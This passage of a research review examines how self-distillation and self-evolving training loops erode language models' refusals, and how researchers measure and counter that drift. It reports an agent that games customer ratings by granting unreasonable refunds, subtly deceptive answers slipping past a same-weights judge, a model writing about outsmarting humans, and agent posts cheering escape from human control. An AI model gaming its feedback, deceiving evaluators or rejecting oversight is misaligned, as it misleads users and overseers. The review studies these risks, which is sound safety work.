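None of these experiments measured the gap for rudeness, evasion or deception, so any claim about alignment is an inference from results on other tasks. Much of alignment seems closest to what Davidson and colleagues call an aesthetic gap, where a model can recognise better work than it can produce but there is no answer key to check the work against. They distinguish this from factual and computational gaps.

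Models can probably judge rudeness and evasiveness better than they can avoid them, because the evidence is in the text. A judge can see that a reply insults the user, or that it runs to three polite paragraphs without stating whether two medicines are safe together. Avoiding these faults while composing a long answer is harder than noticing them afterwards. Models also vary in tone and directness from one attempt to the next, so the judge has different answers to choose from. In the Constitutional AI example, the model readily found the fault in its own advice about the neighbour's wifi.

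A subtle deception may leave no such evidence. Suppose the reply about the medicines is friendly and direct but omits an interaction that matters for this patient. The judge needs knowledge of the interaction to catch the omission, so the task resembles Natural Questions, where filtering barely helped. If the model omitted the interaction because it lacked that knowledge, a judge with the same weights lacks it too. If the model omitted it on purpose, the judge might have the same reason to let it pass.

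A loop could then improve most of a model's answers while making deception more common. Suppose 70 of its 100 answers are good, 20 are rude and 10 are subtly deceptive, and the judge removes nine in ten of the rude answers and keeps everything else. After one round, the share of good answers rises from 70 to 85 per cent, and the share of deceptive ones rises from 10 to 12 per cent because most of the rude ones are gone. If the judge also rates deceptive answers slightly higher than good ones, and each round keeps all the deceptive answers but only 80 per cent of the good ones, deceptive answers make up 30 per cent of the total after five rounds.

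## Recursive self-distillation: a safe model that became unsafe on its own safe answers

Faulty training text or a judge that preferred wrong answers usually caused the harm in the loops described so far. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (October 2026), Karim Abdel Sadek, Federico Di Gennaro and Fanny Yang describe a loop that had no judge and started with only safe answers. They trained two open models on the models' own replies to 20 harmful requests, with the word "Excellent" as the only extra input. Within 120 small updates, both models complied with more than 90% of the harmful requests in a separate test.

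### One model as teacher and student

Dromedary and SOFT both used self-distillation, in which one model is the teacher when its input includes an extra piece of text, the cue, and the student when it does not. In recursive self-distillation, the updated student becomes the next teacher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the teacher after every update, and each update used one request and one answer. Their rounds were therefore much smaller than those of SOFT, which trained on at least a thousand prompts before changing its teacher.

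The student can train on answers that it wrote itself, which researchers call on-policy training. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $f$ is the cue and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The bar marks the teacher, which has the same weights as the student. The update treats the teacher's predictions as fixed, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the cue. The student writes an answer without the cue. The teacher is then given the cue, placed after that answer like a user's reaction, and predicts each token of the answer. Training reduces the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's.

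In off-policy training, the teacher writes the answer, with the cue placed before it:

$$L_{\text{off}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The two losses also put the models in opposite order in the KL divergence. $L_{\text{off}}$ mainly penalises the student for giving too little probability to words that are likely under the teacher, and $L_{\text{on}}$ for giving too much to words that are unlikely under the teacher. Averaged over many answers, the gradient of $L_{\text{off}}$ points in almost the same direction as that of SOFT's loss. The main differences from SOFT are what the cue contains and how often the teacher changes.

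### Twenty requests and three cues

GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the 20 requests, which covered weapons, violence, crime, hacking, self-harm and attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The researchers gave them to Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B and judged every starting answer safe. Qwen refused nearly all the requests in a sentence or two. Phi-4 more often steered the conversation elsewhere, and it answered one request about weapons by discussing household objects for self-defence, so its starting answers were less clearly safe than Qwen's.

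The main cues were "Excellent" and "I like Owls", which is unrelated to the requests. A third cue, "Do not help with my request", was a control. Before any training, the researchers added each cue to test prompts and measured how often the models complied. The two main cues left compliance about the same or lowered it, and the control lowered it sharply.

To measure the effect of training, they tested the model on two sets of harmful requests, neither of which contained the 20 training requests. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, and a small judge model labels each answer as a refusal or compliance. StrongREJECT has 313, and a judge scores how harmful each answer is, from 0 to 100 per cent. The main results are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

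The researchers saved the model after each pass through the 20 requests. Because long runs end in collapse, they discarded versions that gave nonsensical answers more than 5 per cent of the time. From each run, they then reported the remaining version that scored highest for misalignment on held-out questions. A developer who stopped at a different point could therefore have ended up with a safer model.

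### How far safety fell

Compliance on SORRY-Bench rose most when "Excellent" was combined with training on the teacher's answers, from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen and from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4. "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89 per cent. Training on the student's own answers raised compliance less, to between 47 and 57 per cent with "Excellent" and to 73 per cent for Qwen with "I like Owls". The "Excellent" runs also needed more updates when the student wrote the answers (1,000 for Qwen and 600 for Phi-4) than when the teacher did (120 and 80), though the learning rates differed as well.

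With the control cue, compliance fell or stayed close to its starting level, even though the researchers picked the most misaligned version from each run. But the versions they picked from the control runs had mostly trained for only one or two passes, so they had had little time to change.

The misaligned models did as well as before on GSM8K and IFEval, so a developer who tracked only mathematics and instruction following would have seen nothing wrong.

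Developers are unlikely to train a model by repeating one word to it, so the researchers also tried a simulated user, played by a fixed copy of Qwen3 8B. One version of the user was an enthusiastic learner and the other valued practical usefulness. Both had instructions to accept refusals and never press for an answer, and at the start they praised the model for refusing. Qwen3 14B's compliance on SORRY-Bench still rose from 31 per cent to as much as 64 per cent when it trained on the teacher's answers and 55 per cent when it trained on its own. With the enthusiastic learner, the StrongREJECT score reached 41 per cent.

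This is closer to ordinary use, but the simulated users were not entirely neutral. When the model trained on its own answers, they had to react positively to whatever it wrote, including unsafe answers once those appeared. When the teacher wrote the answers, the user stated a preference beforehand, such as a wish for clear and useful explanations. Such a preference may slightly favour answering over refusing, even when the user welcomes refusals.

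### Mixed and harmless training prompts

Replacing some of the 20 harmful requests with harmless ones, such as a question about leap years, gave little protection. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench with "Excellent" as the cue. Each figure comes from a single trained model.

| Harmful requests among the 20 | Qwen, teacher's answers (%) | Qwen, own answers (%) | Phi-4, teacher's answers (%) | Phi-4, own answers (%) |
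|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1 | 31.1 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| 15 | 88.3 | 48.6 | 99.3 | 79.3 |
| 10 | 83.6 | 48.1 | 93.5 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 71.7 | 14.0 | 89.6 | 74.9 |

Only one of the 12 models became safer. When Phi-4 trained on its own answers, the mixtures did more damage than the harmful requests alone, which is hard to explain by the prompts. Some of these runs used a learning rate five times as high, so the size of the effect may depend a good deal on training settings.

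In early trials, training on randomly generated harmless prompts did not make the models unsafe. The researchers then used a search to rank harmless prompts by how far training on each was likely to push the model towards unsafe answers. Training only on the top-ranked prompts raised compliance to 83 per cent for Qwen and 70 per cent for Phi-4 when the teacher wrote the answers. StrongREJECT scores were much lower, at 24 and 21 per cent, so many of the compliant answers probably contained little harmful help.

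Since the search looked for damaging prompts, this result shows that harmless training data can make a model unsafe, but gives little evidence of how often it would. The Phi-4 results give some reason to doubt that ordinary prompts are safe, though. When the researchers trained Phi-4 on the 20 prompts the search had ranked least likely to do damage, its compliance still rose from 26 per cent to 55 per cent with the teacher's answers and 47 per cent with its own. The same procedure lowered Qwen's compliance.

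### Larger models

The researchers repeated the strongest condition on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model became slightly safer. The larger models became more misaligned, and the increase grew with size, reaching 64 points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT for the 32-billion-parameter model. Its SORRY-Bench increase was no larger than the 14-billion-parameter model's 66 points in the main experiment, probably because both models finished near the top of the scale.

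The smaller models complied more often to begin with and so had less room to get worse, which explains part of the trend. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, so a cue shifts their predictions further. They cite *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), which found that self-distillation beat ordinary reinforcement learning by a wider margin in larger models. But those models were learning to program from error messages and test results, and making good use of that feedback is different from being thrown off by a cue like "Excellent".

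### How a small shift could grow

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that each new teacher adds another shift to those already learned.

Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99 per cent of the time, and a cue raises the odds of any other opening by 5 per cent. If the teacher never changes, the student learns this shift once, and other openings rise from 1 per cent of replies to about 1.05 per cent. If every updated student becomes the teacher and the cue always has the same effect, the odds rise by 5 per cent per update. After 120 updates, the odds are about 350 times as high, and the model opens with something other than a refusal 78 per cent of the time.

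The best evidence for this account is that compliance did not rise when the researchers used the same 20 requests and the cue "Excellent" but kept the original model as the teacher throughout. Compliance fell slightly when they simply fine-tuned the models on the 20 safe answers.

They also measured the KL divergence between the original and updated Qwen models at each position in an answer. The divergence grew from pass to pass and was largest in the first few tokens. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when a model was given a safety instruction. Across 500 harmful requests, the instruction changed the model's predictions most in the first ten tokens, especially at words such as "Sure" and "Here", and the effect faded after about the thirtieth token. An answer that starts badly is also hard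 to correct. According to *EOPSA* (2026), even a teacher that can see refusal guidelines stops giving useful corrections late in such an answer.

This evidence shows where the models' answers changed, but not why. Refusals and compliant answers usually differ from the first word, so anything that made a model refuse less would change the first few tokens. A better test would be to keep those tokens from changing during training and see whether safety still declined.

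The direction of the change is also hard to explain. Before training, "Excellent" and "I like Owls" did not make the models comply more often, so repeating the cue's original effect each round should have left the models as safe as they were or made them safer. Random drift is an unlikely explanation because the average over three seeds rose so much and the control cue had no such effect. Perhaps "Excellent" first makes a cheerful opening more likely without making the answer unsafe, and a model that no longer tends to start with an apology later goes on to comply. None of the experiments tests this, and the researchers present their own explanation as a hypothesis.

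Updating the teacher during training can amplify other habits too. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a teacher that could see the solutions. This teacher sounded confident, so the student learned to write shorter answers with fewer expressions of doubt. When the teacher also moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student at each step, the answers became even shorter and accuracy fell further than with a fixed teacher.

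A changing teacher is not always harmful. In programming experiments by Hübotter and colleagues, accuracy peaked at 48.8 per cent with a fixed teacher and 49.3 per cent with a slowly changing one. With a teacher that was always identical to the current student, it peaked at 36.1 per cent and training later broke down. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this last arrangement and did not try a slower-moving teacher, which might have done less damage to safety.

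### Self-distillation that made models safer

Other researchers have used self-distillation to improve the safety of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues gave a frozen copy of the starting model harmful requests, with an instruction saying that the request was harmful and that the model should refuse. They used Meta's Llama Guard, a classifier, to discard any unsafe answers, then trained the model once on the rest. To preserve the model's helpfulness, they also included harmless requests, which it answered without the instruction.

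The researchers measured safety as the average of three rates of harmful answers and one rate of needless refusals, so lower is better. For Qwen3 8B, this average fell from 19.6 to 4.5 per cent, while average accuracy on reasoning tests rose from 76.1 to 78.4. When they dropped the instruction and relied on the classifier alone, the safety figure was 21.3 per cent, slightly worse than at the start. But that version kept a request only if the model had answered it safely five times out of five, so the model mostly trained on requests it could already handle.

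Lee and colleagues also tested the loss $L_{\text{on}}$ given above, with the refusal instruction as the cue and a frozen teacher. The safety average of Qwen3 0.6B fell from 48.2 to 28.9 per cent. So the same formula can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the cue and on whether the teacher changes.

| Cue | Teacher stays frozen | Teacher changes after every update |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to refuse | Safer (Lee and colleagues) | Safer or about the same (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) |
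| Friendly or unrelated | No less safe (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Much less safe (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) |

Three of the four results come from one study, which makes them easier to compare, but the result for a frozen teacher with a friendly cue comes from a single experiment. Using a changing teacher with a refusal cue also risks producing runaway stock refusals, as happened in SOFT's first attempt.

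Fu, Yu and colleagues show how much the cue matters when the teacher is frozen. They wrote 30 candidate safety instructions and measured how often each turned an unsafe answer into a safe one before any training. They trained three models using three instructions with success rates between 9 and 78 per cent. In every model, the instructions that had worked better before training produced safer students. With their best instructions, Qwen3 1.7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 49 to 4 per cent, but the model also began to refuse 12 per cent of harmless requests. A developer with a frozen teacher can therefore test a cue in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran much the same test on the cue "Excellent", but the result did not predict what happened once the teacher began to change.

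The cues in these safety methods also bring in outside information. A person decided which requests were harmful and told the model how to handle them, and in *PolicyAlign* (2026) the teacher model is given a written safety policy. The cue "Excellent" contains no information about harm, so nothing in that loop corrects the model if it starts to drift.

### Learning from real users

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations, and the simulated-user experiment was based on its method. The cue is the user's next message. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the model reprocesses its answer with the complaint in context, and training makes the unwanted words less likely. The teacher changes with the student here too, but in the main experiment the answers came from logs of older OpenAI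 models, so the student's own errors could not enter its training text.

After Qwen3 8B was trained on 14,000 conversations, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent and its IFEval score from 83.9 to 85.0. Qwen3 4B gained eight points on AlpacaEval but lost about one point on difficult mathematics and programming requests. "Alignment" here means helpfulness and following instructions. The benchmarks did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests, so these results don't conflict with those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose models also kept their IFEval scores.

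The two studies seem to disagree about irrelevant feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested cases in which a user changed the subject, such as asking for 27 times 4 after requesting an email. The new message barely altered the model's predictions about its earlier answer, and they concluded that the method is robust to such messages. Yet "I like Owls", which is just as irrelevant, did great damage. A likely reason is that the recursive experiment repeated the same cue after the same 20 requests hundreds of times, so tiny shifts could add up. Across thousands of different conversations, the shifts from unrelated messages would point in different directions and partly cancel out.

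Real feedback can be repetitive too, especially when a model adapts to one person. In another experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, Qwen3 4B trained on its own answers while a simulated user kept asking for short, casual replies. After 50 exchanges, a judge with the same preferences chose the trained model's answers over the original's more than 85 per cent of the time. The researchers warn that users could use this to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and that the method cannot by itself distinguish harmless feedback from hostile feedback. Screening out hostile users would not have kept the model safe in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment, because the simulated users were friendly and accepted every refusal.

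## Self-evolving models: capability rises while safety falls

The models in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* became unsafe after training on requests about weapons and hacking, topics that might have prompted a developer to check for harm. Many other loops train only on mathematics, programming or computer use. These loops are meant to make a model more capable, and they have no step that protects its alignment. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, calls an agent self-evolving if it improves over repeated cycles without human input and does part of the work itself, by choosing its tasks, judging its results or writing its own updates.

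### A model that writes its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a loop that needs no questions or answers written by people. A single language model proposes small programming puzzles and then solves them. Each puzzle comes from a Python program, an input, and the resulting output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples of what it does. The researchers supplied only one program to start from, a function that returns its input unchanged.

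Each training step has four parts:

1. The model sees a few earlier puzzles and proposes a different one.
2. Python runs the proposed program twice. The system discards it if it crashes, gives two different outputs or uses software packages that could damage the computer. Otherwise, the output becomes the answer key.
3. The model tries to solve the puzzle, and Python checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both proposing and solving.

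If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing a puzzle is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model receives a reward of 0.75 for writing a puzzle that it solves in two of eight attempts, and nothing for one that it always or never solves. It therefore gains most from writing puzzles it can only just solve, and has to write harder ones as it improves. When it solves puzzles, it receives 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one.

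The loop raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen programming model's average score from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent on mathematics tests, although the model had practised only on its own programming puzzles. Its combined score was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

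At every step, Python's answers provide external supervision in the form of new facts about what programs do, so Absolute Zero is not a closed loop for programming. But nothing in the loop provides information about harm to people, and the check for dangerous packages only protects the computer. The reward may even discourage refusals, since a model that declined a puzzle would lose points for a wrong or badly formatted answer.

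Zhao and colleagues reported that a Llama model trained this way wrote, while solving a puzzle, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight. However, one strange passage is weak evidence that the model's behaviour changed, and they did not measure safety before and after training.

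### How quickly refusals declined

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with three small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families that already refused harmful requests. They trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, a method for learning mathematics without labelled answers. During training, they tested the models on 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset.

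Before training, the models refused 96 to 99 per cent of harmful requests. Within 200 steps, the refusal rate had fallen by about 15 to 20 percentage points for every combination of model and method. By step 500, it was around 70 to 75 per cent. With EVOL-RL, the Qwen model's rate fell from 99.0 to 69.9 per cent, Gemma's from 98.7 to 75.4 and Llama's from 96.2 to 72.1.

Most of the drop in Gemma's refusal rate came early in training. When Liu and colleagues continued training to 5,000 steps, the rate fell 23 points in the first 500 steps and another 14 in the next 4,500, to 61.2 per cent.

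Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had already tested four models released by the Absolute Zero team, with 7 or 14 billion parameters. All four gave fewer safe answers than before self-training. When Shao and colleagues ran the loop themselves for 200 steps and tested the model every ten, safety gradually declined throughout. The models they started from had not been through ordinary safety training, so Liu and colleagues' results are better evidence of what would happen to a finished assistant.

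Shao and colleagues saw this decline even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A developer could therefore screen every training example and still end up with a less safe model. Brief safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

It is less clear that self-evolution itself caused the decline in safety, because neither study trained a comparison model on a similar amount of human-written mathematics or code. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so any further training without safety examples might have a similar effect. *SEABench* (2026) similarly argues that before-and-after comparisons in research on self-evolving agents don't separate the effects of self-evolution from chance or other causes.

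### Agents that learn from practice

A fall in refusals matters more when a model can act. SEAgent is a 7-billion-parameter agent that learns to operate computer programs by attempting practice tasks, which a second component writes and makes harder as the agent improves. Shao and colleagues tested it before and after training on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety test for agents that use computers. GPT-4o judged whether the agent *intended* to do something unsafe, and found that intent more often after training in most of the risk categories.

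The original agent refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but after training it carried out those instructions and clicked on the sites. Greater skill might help an agent finish a harmful task it was already willing to attempt, but skill alone would not explain why this agent became willing to attempt tasks it used to refuse.

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay fixed. The similarly named SE-Agent keeps written notes on strategies that worked and reads them before the next task. Shao and colleagues had a version that uses a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model take notes on 50 ordinary programming problems. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of requests to write malicious code, down from 99.4 per cent without them. Telling it to treat the notes as "references" and not rules raised the rate to 66.9 per cent. The prompt with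 the notes also urged the agent to learn from past successes, so that wording may have caused some of the drop. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tests the same kind of system, including agents that learned only from harmless household tasks.

In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a customer-service agent remembered how simulated customers had rated its replies. It behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that it began to offer refunds too freely, and its safety collapsed by round 60. The rating was supposed to measure good service, but the agent learned that it could raise the rating by granting unreasonable refunds.

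### Holding part of the model in place

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to find the parts of the model that produce refusals and keep them from changing. They use transcoders, which are small networks that translate the activity in each layer of a model into a long list of features, few of them active at once. For each feature $f$, they calculate how much it contributes to a refusal of prompt $x$:

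$$\text{score}=f(x)\cdot\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)}{\partial f(x)}$$

This score multiplies the feature's activity by the effect of a small change in it. Liu and colleagues calculated the scores on 1,429 prompts from three collections and kept the features that scored highly on all three. They call these features, which made up 1.2 to 1.8 per cent of the total, the safety circuit. Switching them off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2 to 48.7 per cent. Switching off an equal number of random features had no consistent effect.

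Training then maximises

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{i\in S}D\big(f_i(x;\theta_0),\,f_i(x;\theta)\big)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the safety circuit, $\theta_0$ is the model before the loop, and $D$ measures how far a feature's activity has moved from its original value. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. At each step, the researchers calculate the penalty on a sample of 64 reference prompts and leave the other features free to change.

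In the main runs, refusal rates stayed above 95 per cent and the models became about as capable as those trained without the penalty. An alternative, which added a separate safety model's scores to the reward, gave less protection and slowed learning. The penalty also held up in two harder tests:

| Run | Refusals, no penalty (%) | Refusals, with penalty (%) | Capability, no penalty (%) | Capability, with penalty (%) |
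|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters, 500 steps | 69.9 | 98.5 | 64.7 | 64.6 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters, 5,000 steps | 61.2 | 95.8 | 45.8 | 45.4 |

These results are strong, but the paper gives the $\lambda$ used to get them as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The difference matters because, in the paper's test of different values, even 0.5 gave a refusal rate of only about 90 per cent. At 0.8, the model may refuse up to 18 per cent of harmless requests, which many users would find intolerable. The paper also reports the same final refusal rate, 69.85 per cent, for two different models trained without the penalty, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

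One fixed circuit may also not be enough. With the circuit switched off, the Llama model still refused nearly half of the harmful requests, so refusals must have other sources. *SafeEvo* (2026) traced refusal circuits through safety training and found that a model can have more than one and that their structure changes during training. Liu and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that circuits mostly survive fine-tuning. Both findings could be true because the two kinds of training differ, but a longer or different loop might leave the anchored features intact while other features came to determine the answer. The researchers also chose the features for their effect on refusals, so anchoring them gives no assurance about honesty or about how an agent uses its tools.

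The method adds no new judgement about harm once training starts. People chose the harmful prompts beforehand, and the original model's reactions to them are the standard. This is relevant to a theoretical claim that no self-evolving system can stay safe in isolation.

### The argument that isolated systems must become unsafe

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay safe all at once. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another.

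The argument represents the behaviour people want as a probability distribution $\pi^*$ over all possible texts, with nearly all the probability on safe ones. In each round, the agents produce $N$ texts and train to make those texts more likely. $D_t$ is the data for round $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the state of all the agents afterwards. The system counts as isolated if its next state depends only on its current state and chance, with no further input from $\pi^*$. This produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before:

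$$\pi^*\to\Theta_0\to D_1\to\Theta_1\to D_2\to\Theta_2\to\cdots$$

By the data processing inequality, the agents' information about $\pi^*$ cannot increase along this chain. But it could stay the same, so Wang and colleagues need a further argument to show that it declines.

That argument concerns rare behaviour. If a group of safe texts $A$ has probability $P_t(A)$, a sample of $N$ texts misses it completely with probability $(1-P_t(A))^N$. With 1,000 samples, a kind of answer that the agents give once in 1,000 times has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing at all. Wang and colleagues assume that when neither $A$ nor anything similar appears, its expected probability after training obeys

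$$\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1}(A)]\le(1-\eta)\,P_t(A)+r_N$$

where $\eta$ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1 and $r_N$ is a remainder that they leave unspecified.

Their theorem assumes that some safe behaviour people want has already become this rare. The behaviour's probability then tends to shrink further because training seldom reinforces it. The lost probability can go to unsafe texts or to a narrower range of safe ones. In both cases, by the theorem, the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,P_t)$, which the paper uses to measure unsafety, grows.

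### The Moltbook threads and a 20-round test

Wang and colleagues first offer a set of Moltbook threads as evidence. In one, an agent invented a lobster religion called Crustafarianism, and others announced they had joined and began writing doctrine. In another, agents cheered a call for AI to break free of human control. Another agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeatedly posting the same compliment about software architecture.

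The threads vividly illustrate agents going along with one another, but they don't test the theorem. Wang and colleagues picked individual threads and had no comparison group. They call Moltbook "open-ended" in their abstract, which is hard to reconcile with complete isolation. The theorem is also about models that retrain on their own output, which the threads don't show. Some of the interpretations are strained too. In a case they label a collusion attack, an agent posted a secret access key, and the replies warned others not to use it and recommended replacing it at once.

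They also ran two self-evolving systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. One trained a question-writer and a solver by reinforcement learning, and the other accumulated a shared memory. After each round, they attacked the models with 50 harmful requests, using automatically generated text designed to defeat refusals. Attacks on the reinforcement learning system succeeded more often over the rounds, and the average harmfulness of its answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell in both systems, and faster in the one with the memory.

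This agrees with the measurements by Liu and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues. But a model that scores 3.6 out of 5 for harm is already failing badly under attack, so the experiment doesn't show a safe system becoming unsafe. Also, neither system trained the way the theorem describes, since one used reinforcement learning and the other stored memories.

### Whether decline is inevitable

The information argument implies a limit on what a model can know about human values, but a closed loop can still help the model make better use of what it already knows. Dromedary and SOFT did this by training on their own prompted answers.

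The argument about rare behaviour also applies to unsafe answers. A safe model gives these rarely, so they are often missing from its training data. If it gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. By the same reasoning, training should make harmful answers rarer still. The proof does not show that the safe behaviour would disappear first.

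The paper's measure of safety, KL divergence, can also be misleading. Suppose people want a model to refuse a dangerous request plainly half the time and offer safer help the other half. One model refuses plainly 99 per cent of the time and offers safer help 1 per cent of the time. Another does each 40 per cent of the time and helps with the dangerous request the other 20 per cent. The KL divergence is 1.61 for the first model and 0.22 for the second, so the model that never helps with the dangerous request is rated seven times worse. The theorem may therefore be counting a loss of variety in safe responses as a loss of safety.

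The theorem also depends heavily on its assumptions. It does not prove that a loop will reach the stage at which wanted behaviour is rare. It assumes that when the behaviour is missing, training on other texts can't help much, but models often generalise. For example, He and colleagues found that training on one mathematics problem could correct answers to unrelated ones. The unspecified remainder can also cancel the decline. If a behaviour has a probability of 0.0001 and $\eta$ is 0.1, a remainder of just 0.00001 allows the probability to stay the same.

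An isolated system could also keep a frozen copy of its first model. In round 100, the copy would still hold as much information about human values as it did at the start. The anchoring penalty uses the original model's stored reactions in this way. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest, as one remedy, comparing the agents with the original model at intervals and restoring an earlier version if they have drifted too far. A system could do that without outside help, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that staying safe in isolation is impossible.

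So the proof shows that an isolated loop isn't guaranteed to stay safe, but it doesn't show that the loop must become unsafe. The paper's formal conclusion is only that such systems "typically" degrade, which is weaker than the claim in its abstract. The paper does identify a real danger, because if training erases a model's information about harm and nobody kept a copy, the loop has no reliable way to recover it.

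The idea that behaviour fades without practice also fits the measured declines fairly well. A model that trains for 500 steps on mathematics or programming gets few or no harmful requests, so its training rarely or never reinforces refusals. This depends on the tasks in the loop. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) has a model attack itself, defend itself and return to its past failures, and *TriPlay-RL* (2026) also uses self-play to improve safety. Developers can also add an outside supervisor, but these designs suggest that the model could supply some of the missing practice itself.

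### Why the starting point of the measurement matters

A developer can miss such a decline by comparing each new model only with the previous one. Suppose a model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests, and the developer accepts a drop of up to 3 percentage points per round. If the rate falls by 2 points each round, all ten rounds pass the check, and the final model refuses 78 per cent. If the developer instead applies the 3-point limit to the total drop from the original model, the second round fails, because the refusal rate has fallen 4 points to 94 per cent.

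Liu and colleagues' models lost about 25 points over 500 steps, an average of 0.05 points per step. Their test had 520 requests, so each request was worth 0.19 points, more than the average loss per step. Comparing each step with the previous one would therefore have revealed almost nothing, even though the total loss was clear.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, therefore measure drift from the initial model. Their system improves answers through prompts and does not train the weights. In each cycle, Qwen3-8B answers a task, the system scores the answer against a reference solution, and the model receives feedback and tries again. The drift index combines four differences between the current answers and the original ones:

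$$\text{GDI}=0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}}+0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}+0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}}+0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

The researchers set the weights and a limit of 0.44 using a small set of tasks on which people had labelled whether the answers had drifted. They also gave the model explicit constraints, such as writing valid code or not inventing facts. If an answer breaks one, the next prompt points this out. The process stops when any of these things happens:

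- The drift index passes its limit.
- An answer satisfies none of the constraints.
- The estimated risk of losing earlier improvements is too high.
- Quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row.
- The task reaches the maximum number of cycles, usually 20.

The system estimates the risk of losing improvements by extending the recent trend in quality by one cycle and calculating the chance that the score will fall more than a tolerated amount below the previous best. If the best score is 0.80 and the tolerated fall is 0.05, the risk is the chance of scoring below 0.75. With a predicted score of 0.78 and a typical variation of 0.03, that chance is about 16 per cent.

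Sahoo and colleagues tried the system on 63 tasks of each kind:

| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Truthfulness improved least and drifted most, and more than half of its violations were invented facts. The stopping rule for constraints is weak here because it triggers only when an answer breaks every constraint. A model that keeps making things up can therefore continue as long as it satisfies at least one other constraint.

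The study can't show how much the safeguards helped, because the researchers never ran the loop without them. The reference solutions also gave the system external supervision in every cycle, which a self-evolving model may not have. The reporting is careless in places. The paper gives the share of tasks that settled before the cycle limit as both 27.5 per cent and 91.5 per cent, and its count of 173 out of 189 matches the second figure.

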